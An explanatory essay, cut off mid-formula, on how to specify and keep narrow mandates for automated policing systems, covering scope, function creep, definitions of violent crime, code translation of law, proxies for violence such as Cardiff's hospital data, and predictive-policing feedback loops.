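# Specifying and Keeping Narrow Objectives for Automated Law-Enforcement Systems

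## What is a narrow objective for automated policing, and why want one?

An automated law-enforcement system is software or a machine that detects, predicts, identifies or responds to offenses with little or no human decision-making at each step. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Police forces also use facial recognition, which compares faces in images with stored photographs, and license plate readers, which are cameras that log the plate, time and place of each passing vehicle in a searchable database. A government that authorizes such a system may want it to do only one job. An obvious choice is "prevent violent crime", since few people object to that aim and many worry about what else the same tools could do.

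Those three words leave a lot undecided. Suppose a city gives the instruction to a system that has access to street cameras, police records and the patrol dispatcher, and fights tend to break out near a certain bar. The system could send officers to the block every Friday, or pick out people with assault convictions and follow them from camera to camera. It could also wait until a fight starts and raise an alarm, or recommend that the city close the bar at ten. Each option serves the instruction, but they differ greatly in how many people the system watches and what happens to them. The instruction also leaves open what the system should do when a camera that the city installed to spot fights records a stolen car.

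An objective for automated policing can easily confuse detecting crime with preventing it. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, discuss a 300-pound security robot whose maker, Knightscope, described its mission as reducing crime by 50%. They remark in a footnote that the company's chief executive wants to "prevent" crime but is building a more efficient way to detect it, and they ask whether detection will lead to prevention. A city that buys a detection system and calls it prevention is assuming that it will.

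### The steps a system can automate

An automated system can take up to five steps in responding to an event: detecting that something has happened, identifying who did it, predicting what will happen next, deciding what to do, and acting. Hartzog and colleagues group these steps into surveillance, analysis and action, and use the red-light camera as an example. When a car enters the junction on red, a sensor detects it and the camera photographs it. Many systems allow drivers the first 0.1 or 0.2 seconds of red. Software reads the plate and looks up the registered owner, then a printer produces a ticket, which goes out by mail. None of this requires prediction, which is one reason traffic enforcement was so easy to automate. Speed cameras work in much the same way, and *The right to break the law* (Custers, 2023) describes the process in many countries as completely or almost completely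 automatic.

Technology can also remove the opportunity to offend instead of enforcing the law. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law* uses legal scholar Roger Brownsword's distinction between humans governing by rules with technical help, machines applying the rules, and "technological management", in which the design of a thing controls what people can do with it. A speed bump is a crude example of technological management. Custers adds the example of drone software that blocks flight near airports.

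Outside traffic, police in 2026 mostly automate the early steps. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, published in July 2026, lists facial recognition, plate readers, crime-prediction models, video analysis that flags objects or activity in footage, and newer software that drafts police reports and summarizes case files. Vendors and some agencies say that officers review, verify and approve the output, but critics doubt that officers will scrutinize it enough. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, expects police to put their data into a model, ask it for the most likely suspect and then work backwards to check the answer. He calls this "agentic policing". No known police force runs all the steps without people for a serious offense.

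### Objective, constraint, mandate, scope

An objective is the outcome that the system exists to bring about, such as fewer serious assaults. A constraint is a limit that holds even when breaking it would serve the objective. For example, a ban on reading private messages applies even when reading them would prevent a stabbing. If the ban gave way whenever the stakes rose, it would be only a preference. Without constraints, the objective would permit searching every home in the city as long as this prevented some assaults. A mandate is the objective and the constraints together, in the form that the authorizing body gives them.

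The scope of a mandate is what it covers, and it has five dimensions.

- Offenses: which crimes may set the system in motion. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a design for a national identity layer for AI agents in China, includes a warning that an authority with tracing powers for serious crime may in time use them for administrative infractions and civil disputes.
- People: whom the system may watch, search or flag. Under EU rules airlines must send the booking records of all their passengers to police authorities. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, report 23,877,277 entries for Austria alone, from a period when not every airline there had yet joined.
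- Data: which records the system may use, and for what purpose somebody first collected them. The EU built its Eurodac fingerprint database to handle asylum claims, and *How to Do It Right* (2022) recounts how police and other law-enforcement agencies later gained access to it.
- Permitted actions: what the system may do with a result. Iowa City drafted an ordinance that bars the use of automatic traffic cameras, plate readers and drones to enforce traffic law unless an officer or parking attendant is at the scene, witnesses the event and personally hands over the ticket.
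- Place and time: where and when the system may run. A red-light camera covers one junction, and only while the light is red.

A system can be narrow on one dimension and have no limit on another, and passenger screening is the clearest case. The title of the EU directive behind it limits use of the records to terrorist offenses and serious crime, a fairly narrow list, but there is no practical limit on people, because everyone who flies is in the database. Saying that a system "only targets serious crime" therefore describes just one of the five dimensions. A red-light camera is narrower on almost every dimension. It covers one offense in one place for a few seconds at a time, and the worst outcome is a ticket.

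People reasonably disagree about when a person falls within a system's scope. James Clapper, as US Director of National Intelligence, compared the bulk storage of private communications to a library in which most of the books will never be opened. On his view, care is needed when an analyst chooses what to read, so wide collection is compatible with narrow use. Hartzog and colleagues discuss his remark alongside a British program called Optic Nerve, which according to leaked documents saved webcam images from more than 1.8 million Yahoo accounts in six months of 2008, whether or not the users were intelligence targets. Saving the images intruded on those users even if nobody ever looked at them. A mandate therefore has to state separately whom the system may record and whom an officer may look up.

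### Function creep

Mandates can also change over time, which is usually called function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term, although nobody had written a paper on the concept. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. The change is "transformative" because it turns the system into a different kind of system, and it happens "imperceptibly" because people mistake it for more of the same.

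That last element separates function creep from ordinary innovation, since new uses for old tools are often welcome. In the fuller summary in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, Koops is concerned with cases where a system's function has changed qualitatively and nobody has acknowledged that the change calls for discussion. Adensamer and Klausner give the example of US immigration officers who ran facial recognition searches on databases holding millions of driver's license photographs. The photographs were the same, but the databases, which had been records of drivers, were now used to pick one face out of millions.

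Under Koops's test, a change must be imperceptible to count as creep. If a legislature openly debates opening an asylum database to the police and then votes for it, the change may be wrong, but it is hard to call it imperceptible. *How to Do It Right* still treats Eurodac as a famous case of creep because it uses the term in a looser sense, in which any reuse without the consent of the person concerned qualifies.

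Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI ethics, rejects the framework more thoroughly in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*. He argues that repurposing is the normal condition of algorithmic systems, that face recognition is built to be reused, and that talk of "creep" flatters the people in charge by implying that they had control to begin with. He has a point about the technology, since a camera network that can find a murderer can find anyone. The limits must therefore come from something other than what the system can do. But if change is constant, a written baseline becomes more useful, because an overseer needs something to compare the current system with. A mandate that fixes all five dimensions provides that baseline. Purpose limitation, the legal rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, provides it only for the data dimension.

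### Why want a narrow mandate?

One reason to want a narrow objective is proportionality, the idea that the intrusion should match the harm it prevents. Automated surveillance puts a small burden on a great many people to find a few. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) points out that when software screens passenger records, even a very low error rate will flag far more innocent travelers than terrorists. Suppose 10 million people fly, 50 of them are terrorists, and the software catches all 50 but wrongly flags one innocent traveler in a thousand. Police then receive the names of about 10,000 innocent people along with the 50 terrorists. A society might accept that to stop a bombing, but it would be strange to accept much the same burden on innocent people to recover parking fines.

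A narrow mandate probably also helps to win public consent, though it does not guarantee it. At least 30 American cities have ended or cancelled contracts for plate readers since early 2025, according to an NPR count cited by The Spokesman-Review, amid concern about surveillance and data sharing. Data sharing is a complaint about scope, so tighter mandates might have saved some of those contracts. But red-light cameras are about as narrow as automated policing gets, and 59% of voters in Arlington, Texas, still backed a ban on them. When the Iowa Senate voted in 2018 to ban traffic cameras, supporters of the ban said that drivers deserved "a sporting chance" of getting away with violations. Camera revenue may contribute to the distrust. Philadelphia took in $17 million from red-light cameras in 2013.

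The most developed argument for a narrow objective is that enforcement can become too effective. Legislators wrote most laws assuming that catching offenders takes effort, so police would pursue the cases that mattered and let the rest go. Automation removes that effort. In an earlier experiment, Hartzog and colleagues found that an automated system could issue a typical driver more than 500 tickets during a one-hour commute, about one every seven seconds, on a route where at most two police cars waited on any given day. A human officer would never issue tickets at that rate, which is why the figure sounds absurd and why nobody had needed to write down the reasons for restraint.

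Custers goes further, arguing that if technology catches or blocks every violation, citizens lose a way of showing that a rule is unfair, courts see fewer cases in which they could soften it, and a shortage of staff no longer forces prosecutors to choose which cases to pursue. He compares law to a species that needs variation to adapt, but the examples support the argument better than the analogy does. Many Western countries stopped prosecuting blasphemy in the 1970s and 1980s, and many of them have since repealed the offense. Schneier's *The Value of Breaking the Law* relays a similar argument about Minnesota, which legalized same-sex marriage in 2013 but whose sodomy laws had made homosexuality itself effectively illegal until 2001. It is hard to picture a campaign for same-sex marriage there if the police had jailed every offender on sight. These cases don't prove that lax enforcement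 caused the reforms, but they make it plausible that perfect enforcement would have delayed them.

The argument against perfect enforcement is strongest for laws against jaywalking, marijuana and sodomy. It is weaker for homicide, because people learn little about the fairness of homicide law from murderers who escape. Hartzog and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain on this point: "Few would choose to tolerate a murder". Custers also thinks that society should choose which rules demand unconditional compliance and which should not be perfectly enforced. Read this way, the case against perfect enforcement supports limiting automated policing to a short list of offenses, with serious violence at the top.

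Hartzog and colleagues would not go quite so far, since they distrust zero tolerance in general and think that software handles context badly. Context matters in judging violence. A camera can register a punch, but whether the punch was self-defense depends on what came before it. They recommend that whoever automates one stage of the process preserve inefficiency and human judgment at another. In Modesto, California, a police officer spent a few hours a day checking every red-light case by hand, usually about 40 a morning. He rejected some 20% of them, which would otherwise have become tickets for the drivers to contest.

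### The case against

A narrow objective leaves most offenses to human discretion, which can be arbitrary or worse. Elizabeth Joh, a legal scholar whose work Hartzog and colleagues discuss, points out that traffic stops are often pretexts to look for evidence of other crimes, and that police single out minority drivers for them. Cameras that ticketed every speeder alike would remove the pretext, but a system limited to violent crime would leave it in place. Adensamer and Klausner also list more uniform treatment of similar cases as a benefit of automation.

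They also explain why uniformity can backfire. A biased caseworker who handles twelve cases a day affects about 3,000 people a year, some of whom may manage to see a colleague instead. If thirty offices with ten caseworkers each have to use software with the same bias, it affects up to 900,000 people a year, none of whom can avoid it. They call the first "retail bias" and the second "wholesale bias". So automation does not by itself make policing more or less arbitrary, and much depends on whether anyone tests the software. Voters can at least see and dispute the selection of offenses in a published mandate, unlike one officer's choice at the roadside.

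Custers concedes that too wide a gap between the rules and their enforcement leads people to take the rules less seriously and weakens legal certainty. He also denies that citizens have any right to break the law. If there were a right here, he argues, it would be an officer's right not to enforce the law, and he suggests that officers who depart from a rule should have to explain why.

A narrow mandate also leaves out some victims. Many definitions of violent crime would exclude drunk drivers, who kill people without meaning to. Michael Rich, another legal scholar whom Hartzog and colleagues quote, considers drunk driving the easiest crime to make impossible by technical means, and his other candidates include cyberstalking and the distribution of child sexual abuse images. Victims of those offenses could fairly ask why the system helps assault victims but not them. Proportionality only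 partly answers them, since some non-violent harms are graver than some assaults. The same problem arises when there may be no crime at all. Flock Safety, a large American supplier of plate readers, says its cameras have helped agencies find missing people. A city that limits its cameras to violent crime must either give up that use or name it in the mandate.

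## How can "violent crime" be defined precisely enough for a machine?

A police officer told to deal with violent crime can mostly rely on her own judgment to recognize it, but software needs a rule, written in advance, that sorts every incident in or out. The drafter can list the offenses that count, choose a prison term and include every offense that carries it, or describe the physical harm the system is meant to prevent.

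### Official definitions disagree

In its national statistics, the FBI counts four offenses as violent crime: murder and nonnegligent manslaughter, rape, robbery, and aggravated assault. Aggravated assault is roughly an attack meant to cause severe injury, usually with a weapon, so a punch that leaves a bruise normally falls outside the category.

Police in England and Wales record a category called "violence against the person". It covers homicide, assaults with and without injury, stalking and harassment, and deaths and serious injuries from illegal driving. It excludes rape and robbery, which have their own headings. The FBI's count of violent crime includes robbery but not stalking. Statisticians can work around these differences by adding up whichever headings they need, but a city that copies one of these categories into a mandate adopts its odd inclusions and omissions as policy.

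In July 2022, the New Orleans city council partly reversed a ban on facial recognition, letting police use the software and cellphone surveillance towers to investigate crimes on a list the city wrote itself. According to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022), the list has 39 violent crimes, "including murder, rape, stalking and battery of a police officer". Murder and rape are clearly violent, but stalking may involve no physical contact, and a shove can count as battery.

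The city's police then adopted a different test in the New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022), which took effect that October. It defines a crime of violence as a felony involving "the infliction or threatened infliction of serious bodily injury or death". A man who watches a woman's house for weeks without threatening her is committing a crime on the council's list, but he probably falls outside the department's definition. To support its definition, the department cites a section of Louisiana's criminal code that has its own long list, which includes purse snatching. An investigator could thus find three versions of "violent crime" by following the references in one document.

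### Six incidents under three drafts

Suppose a city is choosing between three drafts.

- The list: the FBI's four offenses, plus stalking and battery of a police officer from the New Orleans ordinance.
- The sentence threshold: any offense that carries a maximum of three years or more in prison. The penalties below are those of England and Wales.
- The harm test: the New Orleans police definition without the word "felony", so any crime that inflicts or threatens serious bodily injury or death.

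| Incident | List | Sentence threshold | Harm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man waits outside his former partner's house every evening but never speaks to her | In | Depends on the fear or distress he causes | Out |
| A burglar enters a house while the family is asleep | Out | In | Out |
| A man texts his neighbor that he is going to kill him | Out | In | In |
| A thief pulls a purse off a woman's shoulder and runs | Depends on the force used | In | Out |
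| A man keeps an illegal pistol in a drawer | Out | In | Out |
| A drunk driver kills a pedestrian | Out | In | In |

The drafts disagree on all six cases. The list covers only the stalker for certain, the harm test covers the texted threat and the drunk driver, and the sentence threshold covers nearly everything.

A drafter has more work to do on the uncertain entries. The basic stalking offense in English law carries a maximum sentence of less than a year. A more serious offense, with a maximum of ten years, applies when the stalker makes the victim fear violence or causes her serious alarm or distress. Whether the man outside the house meets the threshold therefore depends on his former partner's state of mind, which no camera records. The purse snatching is robbery if the thief uses force against the woman and theft if the strap slides off, so the classification can depend on whether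 she held on. American and English police both make this distinction.

The harm test covers the drunk driver because it depends on what happened to the victim, not on what the driver intended. A small change in wording would exclude him. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the US Supreme Court considered a drunk driver who had injured two people, under a federal definition that requires the "use" of physical force against another. The court held that he had not committed a crime of violence, since nobody "uses" force on another person by accident. A city should therefore base its definition on injury if it wants the mandate to include drunk drivers, and on force or intent if it doesn't.

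### How each draft stretches

The sentence threshold is the worst of the three at picking out violence, though it looks the most objective. In England and Wales, theft carries a maximum of seven years, while common assault, which covers a slap that leaves no real injury, carries a maximum of six months. Under the three-year threshold, police could use the system to find a bicycle thief but not a man who hits strangers on the bus. Raising the threshold to five years would not help, because theft would still qualify and common assault still would not.

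Legislatures also change penalties for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Until 2022, damage to a memorial in England that cost less than £5,000 to repair usually carried a maximum of three months in prison. After protesters attacked statues, Parliament raised the maximum to ten years regardless of the repair cost. Under a three-year threshold, that change would have allowed a system for serious crime to cover graffiti on a war memorial, without anyone amending the system's mandate. A drafter can prevent this by fixing the penalties as they stood on the day of authorization, though the threshold then amounts to a fixed list of crimes. Using the likely sentence instead of the legal maximum would exclude most bicycle thieves, but police would have to guess the offender's record and motives when they may not yet know who the offender is.

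A list is harder to stretch by accident because someone has to add to it, though people do add to it. The ACLU of Louisiana opposed a later bill on facial recognition in New Orleans, complaining that it extended the list to nonviolent and minor offenses such as identity theft and pickpocketing. Opponents could point to those new entries, but a broad phrase next to the list is harder to notice. The 2022 police policy refers in one place to requests aimed at people suspected of a crime of violence. Elsewhere it allows requests for a "law enforcement purpose", which the department defines to include the investigation of any "violation of law" and suspicious activity possibly related to a "public safety issue". The department ties this to the city code and separately bars searches over minor offenses unless they form part of a serious case, but a programmer who implemented the defined term literally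 would still allow almost any request.

The harm test comes closest to what most people mean by violence, but it becomes much broader if it includes the risk of harm. A test that covers conduct that "creates a risk of" serious injury also covers speeding, and perhaps selling drugs. There are reasonable arguments for including risk, since a burglar might wake the family and a pistol in a drawer is there to shoot someone. But American courts spent years trying to apply a federal sentencing law that counted as violent any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck the phrase down as too vague. A city should not expect software to apply such wording consistently when judges with full records and months to think could not.

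Combining drafts can help, but adding a test with "and" can only narrow the mandate, while adding one with "or" can only widen it. The list and the harm test admit none of the six incidents as described if both must be met, but they admit the stalker, the texted threat and the drunk driver if either is enough. The New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, an undated draft revision, uses "or" to join its grounds for locating a person: an arrest warrant, the need to prevent a crime that would cause serious bodily injury or death, a crime on the council's list, or a missing person. EU law on airline passenger records instead requires both a listed offense and a maximum sentence of at least three years.

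For most cities, the best starting point is probably a closed list of offenses with a harm test that every incident must also pass. The list gives the public specific offenses to debate, and the harm test excludes incidents such as a shove that is technically a battery. But the test also excludes stalking without a threat, even if the list names it. A city that wants to protect stalking victims would have to exempt that offense from the harm test and say so in the mandate.

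### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Even a good definition has to be translated into code by a programmer. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment that tested how much a law can change in that translation. They picked speeding, about the easiest law they could find, because enforcing it only requires a program to compare two numbers. Speeding is a strict liability offense in most places, so a prosecutor need not prove that the driver meant to speed or even knew it. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* notes that this should make it ideal for an algorithm.

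The researchers recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius from its on-board computer during an hour-long commute and built a dataset of speed limits by hand. They gave both datasets to 52 programmers, who each worked alone and had two weeks to write software that would count the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy.

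The participants worked in three groups. The researchers asked one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. They gave the third a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and a spoken briefing to clarify the requirements.

In the experiment behind the 500-ticket commute, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

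Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver does 58 in a 55 mph zone for three minutes. A program that treats each reading as an offense issues 180 tickets. One that merges consecutive readings into a single offense issues one ticket, and one that allows a tolerance of five miles per hour issues none. All three apply the same limit to the same data, and the traffic code does not settle which one is right, because its drafters pictured an officer with a radar gun who would stop the car once. Even a careful driver needs some tolerance, since the test car exceeded the limit on hilly roads with its cruise control set exactly at the limit.

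The programmers had little faith in the results. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) recounts that when the researchers asked them whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The remaining programmer would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

Part of the spread in the experiment comes from its design, because the groups had different instructions. A programmer told to enforce the intent of a speed limit should issue fewer tickets than one told to enforce its letter, so the full range does not measure how far people disagree about the same instruction. The programmers were also students with no legal training, and they all worked from one drive. Lawyers might have done better, but there is some evidence against assuming so. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* (Escher, 2022) describes an ongoing experiment in which experts in law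 and in computer science built tools to interpret a statute. Its preliminary results show "considerable variation" in how both kinds of expert understood and encoded the law.

The counting problem mostly disappears for violent crime, since each stabbing is a single event. It comes back for stalking, because English law requires conduct on at least two occasions, and someone has to decide whether forty texts in one night are one occasion or forty. The tolerance problem remains in full, since a program needs some rule for how hard a shove has to be to count.

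With violence, unlike speeding, the data often lack the decisive facts. The Prius recorded everything needed to apply the speeding law, but a video of a fight may not show whether two friends were only wrestling. Culpability was the first obstacle that the researchers raised at the conference, and they doubted that anyone could automate laws that depend on it. Even a threat sent by text can't be judged by its words alone, because the same message can be a crime from a former husband and a joke from a brother. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the sender of a threat was at least reckless about how the recipient would take it.

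This does not prove that automated systems cannot work with violent crime. The programmers in the experiment had to decide guilt and issue a penalty, whereas more errors are acceptable in a system that only asks an officer to look at a screen. The experiment does show that whoever writes the code makes any choice the mandate leaves open. The researchers drew a similar lesson and warned against giving the job to outside contractors, since small details called for decisions by someone with real rule-making authority. They also wanted a standards body for such systems, and code that outsiders could examine.

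The New Orleans draft revision has a gap of this kind. One paragraph lets police use facial recognition to locate anyone with a valid arrest warrant against them, but a later paragraph refers only to warrants for crimes on the council's list. A programmer could follow the first paragraph and load every wanted shoplifter into the system, or follow the second and leave them out, and could claim to have implemented the policy either way.

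### Who classifies the incident?

A machine can easily apply a list of offenses once somebody has named the offense. In practice, several people name it in turn, each with different information. A woman calls the emergency line and says she has been robbed, as many people do when something of theirs is gone. The call-taker picks "robbery" from a menu. An officer arrives and learns that the thief lifted the purse from the back of a chair, so he records a theft. A detective may later find that the thief showed a knife to a waiter on the way out. The prosecutor chooses a charge based partly on what she can prove, and the court makes the final decision, perhaps a year later.

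A system that reacts within seconds has only the call-taker's label or one that its own software has assigned to a sound or image. A mandate that covers "robbery" without specifying whose classification counts therefore defaults to the least informed one. If the label also gives officers access to the cameras, an officer who wants that access has a reason to record an incident as a robbery.

The New Orleans policy of 2022 deals with slower decisions, in which an investigator already has a picture of a suspect. On a form that serves as a sworn affidavit, the investigator names the listed crime and, unless the case is urgent, certifies that other reasonable ways of identifying the person have failed. A supervisor approves the request and an intelligence unit checks it. Insurance Journal reported that the ordinance required a judge's approval, but the police policy requires only a supervisor's.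 Either way, the investigator who wants the search names the crime, and the reviewers start from that account.

The department has only a partial way to catch mistakes afterwards. Within 30 days the investigator must report whether the search helped, and the department records the listed crime, whether the software found a match, and whether an arrest or charges followed. It does not have to record what the charges were, so if half of the searches justified by robbery ended in charges of simple theft, the totals would not show it. A reviewer would have to pull each case file using the incident numbers on the forms. Adding a field for the final charge would fix this.

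### When the category is uncertain

Often nobody can say at first whether an incident falls within the mandate, so the system needs an instruction for uncertain cases. How sure it should be before acting depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is in scope, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the harm of acting if it is not. Acting makes sense when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*).

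When a camera picks up a possible fight, sending a patrol car to a false alarm wastes a few minutes, so the benefit *B* might be nine times the cost *C*, and a 10% chance of real violence would be enough to send one. Running facial recognition on everyone in the picture is a far greater intrusion if the "fight" is teenagers playing. If *B* and *C* are equal for facial recognition, the system should not run it when the chance of real violence is below 50%.

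However, the authorizing body should set the final threshold for each kind of action, and not leave it to the formula, the vendor or the officer on duty. With the formula alone, someone who puts a high enough value on preventing a murder can lower almost any threshold to nearly zero, and the limits then no longer constrain the system. Below the threshold, the system can still alert a person, who can look at the footage and decide what it shows. Hartzog and his colleagues advise preserving human judgment somewhere in the process, which is useful here because the person can find out what the camera missed.

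Emergencies need a separate rule. The New Orleans draft revision lets officers use software that follows people by clothing or vehicle to stop a crime that would cause serious injury or death. It requires a lieutenant's express approval "when feasible" and a written record in every case. That is sensible when, for example, a man is walking toward a school with a rifle. Because "feasible" can also be interpreted broadly, the rule would be safer with a time limit, after which the search stops unless someone has confirmed that the crime fits the category.

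Labels also change after the system has acted. If a suspected robbery turns out to be a theft, the system should stop searching and delete what it collected under the wrong label. It is harder to correct the label when an incident outside the mandate later falls within it, because the footage that police need may already be gone. For example, a man who seemed to have a minor head injury may die three days later, making the incident a homicide. A city could keep uncertain material for a short fixed period in a form that nobody can search, and release it only if the incident is reclassified as one the mandate covers. Because this means storing pictures of people the mandate may not cover, the retention period should be as short as the city can accept.

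## What should the system measure and predict?

Even with a good definition of violent crime, a system can count only the incidents that somebody records. Suppose one man smashes a glass into another man's face in a bar. The bar staff may call the emergency line or simply clean up. The victim may tell a nurse what happened or say that he fell. Police may record a wounding, a lesser assault or nothing, and they may never arrest anyone. Months later, a survey interviewer may happen to visit the victim. Calls, hospital visits, police records, arrests and survey answers are all proxies for violence, meaning quantities that people measure in place of the outcome they care about.

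A city needs a proxy for violence to judge whether the system reduces it, and the builders need a proxy event for the software to predict from past records. If they use arrests for both, the system can look successful while violence stays the same.

### Five proxies for violence

| Proxy | What it misses | Who can change the figure without changing the violence |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Attacks for which police arrest nobody | Officers, by choosing whom to investigate |
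| Recorded crime | Attacks that victims don't report or police don't write down | Officers and supervisors, by rejecting or reclassifying reports |
| Emergency calls | Violence that nobody is willing or able to call about | Callers, with false or repeated calls, and call-takers, with the code they pick |
| Victim surveys | Homicides, people with no home address, and most detail about place | The statistics agency, with its questions and counting rules |
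| Hospital injury data | Threats, slight injuries, and patients who stay away or hide the cause | Patients, reception staff, and managers who set the rules for admission |

Arrests are the weakest of the five. In the first half of the 2010s, Chicago police made an arrest in fewer than half of homicides and fewer than 10% of nonfatal shootings, according to *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022). Software trained on those arrests would have no information about who fired in most of the shootings. It also could not distinguish people who shoot from people whom police arrest, and the two groups will differ if officers watch some neighborhoods more closely than others. If success were measured by arrests, a system that prevented violence would score worse, because police would have fewer people to arrest.

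Recorded crime includes attacks with no known suspect, but it depends on victims coming forward. *Matching study using health and police datasets for characterising interpersonal violence* cites a US household survey in which victims had not reported 52% of violent incidents between 2006 and 2010. It also reports that injured hospital patients stay silent because they fear reprisals, don't want police looking into their own conduct, or doubt that police will do anything. These reasons probably weigh most with gang members and with people who live with their attacker, so the gaps are not random. If a police force earns more trust, recorded violence can rise while real violence falls. Police records do have the clear advantage of detail about place. *Change in alcohol outlet density and alcohol-related harm to population health (CHALICE)*, a Welsh study, describes them as the most detailed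 and accurate source for a single street or bar.

People make emergency calls before any officer decides what to record, so a commander can't easily lower the number of calls. But the count can include six calls about one street fight and miss a beating in a kitchen that nobody reported.

Surveys reach victims who told nobody, and the police are not involved in them. The results arrive too late and cover too few people to show which streets are dangerous, and the counting rules can leave out many crimes. Until 2019, the official survey for England and Wales counted at most five incidents in a series of similar attacks on the same person, so a woman whose husband beat her every week added only five assaults to the total.

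The proxies agree more closely as the harm gets worse. Few killings go unrecorded. Illinois requires health care providers to report gunshot wounds to police, and Heller and colleagues cite surveys in which almost all jail inmates who had survived a shooting said they had sought treatment. Outcomes are therefore easiest to measure accurately under a mandate limited to deaths and shootings, but they are also hardest to predict because those events are rare.

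### Police targets and Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Recorded crime is a good example. Suppose a police chief tells a district commander that robberies must fall by 10% this year. The commander can try to prevent robberies, which is difficult, or she can ask a sergeant to review every robbery report. If a victim isn't sure whether the thief pushed her, the sergeant can reclassify the robbery as a theft. Each decision is defensible on its own, but together they can reduce recorded robberies by 10% without preventing any.

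Inspectors and reporters have found that police misrecorded crimes on a large scale. In 2014 the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales estimated that police failed to record about 19% of the crimes reported to them, and a third of violent offenses. The inspectors mostly blamed heavy workloads and poor supervision, although some officers also described pressure from targets. That year the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from the police figures. The Los Angeles Times found, also in 2014, that the city's police had logged nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offenses in a single year. Neither finding shows how much of the error was deliberate, but a city that relied on the figures would have been misled either way.

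Automation can make this worse. Software trained on the commander's reports would predict few robberies in her district and recommend fewer patrols there. If the department also used software to classify incoming reports, and adjusted that classifier whenever recorded violence went up, it could start downgrading offenses without anyone asking for that.

Adding more police measures doesn't help much when the same people produce all of them. Judging the system by a number that police don't control works better.

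### Counting injuries in Cardiff

The best-known example comes from Cardiff, Wales. Emergency department receptionists asked patients injured in violence where and when it happened and what weapon the attacker used. The hospital removed the names and passed the answers to the police and the city, which used them to move patrols and deal with particular bars and streets. According to the same matching study, police knew nothing about half to two-thirds of the violence that led to hospital treatment.

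Curtis Florence, Jonathan Shepherd and colleagues evaluated the program in the *BMJ* in 2011. They compared Cardiff with 14 similar cities from 2000 to 2007, covering 33 months before the data sharing began and 51 months after.

| Monthly rate per 100,000 people | Cardiff, before | Cardiff, after | Other cities, before | Other cities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for violence | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
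| Woundings in police records | 54 | 82 | 54 | 114 |
| Less serious assaults in police records | 15 | 20 | 42 | 33 |

Hospital figures show that serious injuries fell in Cardiff during the program while they rose in the comparison cities. After adjustment, admissions in Cardiff were 42% lower than predicted from the comparison cities. Police records alone would have made the program look like a failure, because recorded woundings rose by half. The rise in minor assaults is harder to interpret. Officers may have been reaching fights before anyone got badly hurt, or they may have been recording more of what they saw.

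This was not a randomized trial, and a single city can change for many reasons. Hospital data have also not always been available. *All-Wales licensed premises intervention (AWLPI)*, a trial that ran in bars until 2014, relied on police records because some areas lacked emergency department data. Since 2022, health services in England and Wales have had a legal duty to share data on violent injuries, and *Self-harm and Violence Presenting to Emergency Care Registry (SAVER) project* describes a minimum data set, based on Cardiff's, that all emergency departments in both countries now collect.

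The program depends on patients telling a receptionist the truth, and they have less reason to do so if they think she works with the police. Since 2019 Cardiff has also had a joint team of police and health staff that identifies individual patients hurt in violence and refers them to services. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Emergency Department–Based Violence Intervention Programs* reports that the team now takes referrals from across the hospital and from family doctors, while the anonymous data sharing continues. A city that copies both should keep the data sharing well separated from the team's work. If an automated system could look up who came in with a knife wound, some wounded people would stop coming to the hospital, and the city would lose its best measure of violence.

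### Patrols that create their own evidence

Police can unintentionally distort a record just by being present. Officers find drugs and illegal guns where they look for them, so software that uses those finds to decide where officers should look next learns partly from its own decisions. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a simple model to work out the consequences in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

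A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for recorded crimes in A and black balls for recorded crimes in B. Each day goes as follows.

1. The precinct draws a ball at random and puts it back. Red sends the officer to A, and black sends her to B.
2. She finds a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate of that area.
3. If she finds one, the precinct adds a ball of that area's color, which makes another visit there more likely.

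Suppose first that the two areas have equal crime rates, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol A more. The long-run share of patrols does not drift toward an even split. It settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls, with an average of 60% for A. The officer finds more crime in A only because she goes there more, so she never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

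If the true rates differ, the result is more extreme. Write *n* for the number of balls of each color and λ for the true crime rates. The chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is

*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>)

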